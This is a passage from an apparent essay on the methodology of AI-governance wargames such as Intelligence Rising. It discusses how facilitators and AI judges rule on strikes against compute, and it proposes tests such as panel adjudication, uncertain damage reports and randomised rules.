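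Conclusions about strikes on compute are more fragile, because most games contain few such strikes and the outcome of each may depend on one or two rulings. In the California game, the facilitator's decision about how much talent Alphabet lost left it with a single die for AGI. Another facilitator might have left it four dice, and people might now say that the attack failed.

Epstein's data also show how a game's rules can make actions of all kinds look easy. Players put their own chance of success at about 59% on average, but the rules gave them 74%. The rules start from the player's estimate, then add as many as three points for the balance of arguments for and against the action, which the player also supplies. A player who thinks of more arguments for an attack than against it therefore gets better odds than they estimated. Intelligence Rising is not known to have such a rule, but a facilitator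 who rewards a well-argued plan does something similar.

These results all come from AI judges in one scenario, run on the author's own system. Human facilitators may or may not be more consistent. The experiment also had no correct answer to check against, so it shows that rulings vary but not which ones were right.

### Tests that a designer could run

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked one facilitator to run the story, advise players in private and decide the outcomes of their missile strikes. Having a separate team decide those outcomes would make it easier to see how much the game depends on them. Epstein describes a method from professional wargaming in which each member of a panel estimates the odds alone, everyone reveals their number at once, and the panel uses the median. The panel should also record how far apart the estimates were, though in Epstein's experiment that spread did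 not predict which rulings were unstable. Some members should know about data centers and missile defence, since people who share a misconception can agree on a wrong estimate.

Players should also be uncertain about the results of strikes. An attacker who hears that the strike "succeeded" knows more than outside experts knew about Yandex's supercomputers after the real attacks. The adjudicators could say that satellite images show between 18 and 27 of the 30 sites on fire, that the state of the chips is unknown, and that better information will come next turn. The attacker then has to decide whether to strike again or negotiate, and the defender can bluff about what survived. If players order fewer strikes under these conditions, the clear results in earlier games were part of what made strikes attractive.

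Play should continue for at least as long as the defender needs to recover. With turns of one to three months, that means three to nine more turns after the strike. These would take a long time to play, though the facilitator could spend less time on each turn once the crisis was over. It would also help to hide the end date, for example by rolling a die after each turn and stopping on a one, so that no player could count on escaping retaliation.

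When play continues, the games diverge and become hard to compare. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this by giving every team the same second move, whatever it had chosen in the first, but this meant that no team faced the consequences of a bad decision. Epstein similarly fixed the players' actions in advance, which made it possible to attribute changed outcomes to the adjudicator but not to see how players would have reacted. A designer could use both approaches, replaying old games to find out how much the results of strikes depend on the damage rule, and running live games to see how players respond.

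To measure the bias, the organisers would have to vary the rules at random. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a precedent, a game about cyber escalation designed by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano. More than 250 people played it, each with one of four briefing packets that varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. A game about strikes on compute could give half of the groups the halving rule and the other half the 30 sites, and tell some groups in each half which turn would be the last.

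The main obstacle is finding enough players. The 107 experts in the Taiwan experiment made up 21 teams, and the same number would fill only about ten games of Intelligence Rising, or two or three for each version of the rules. That would be enough to detect only a very large effect. A more realistic rule might also change what strikes achieve without changing how often players order them. The human teams in the Taiwan experiment responded to whether China was trying to escalate, but how well the crew had trained on the new weapon made no significant difference, and the weapon's accuracy had at most a weak effect. Players of Intelligence Rising may pay as little attention to damage tables.

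The easiest change would be to record players' reasons. Downes-Martin thinks that games go wrong when players' decisions become the main product and the reasoning behind them is lost. The facilitator's form for Intelligence Rising records how strongly military action featured, but not why anyone chose it. Before each strike, the player could write two sentences about what it was meant to achieve and how well they expected it to work, and the adjudicators could write two explaining the damage. In the game with the missiles, the player's note would show whether the attacker wanted to stop superintelligence, gain something to bargain with, or make a dramatic move before the game ended.
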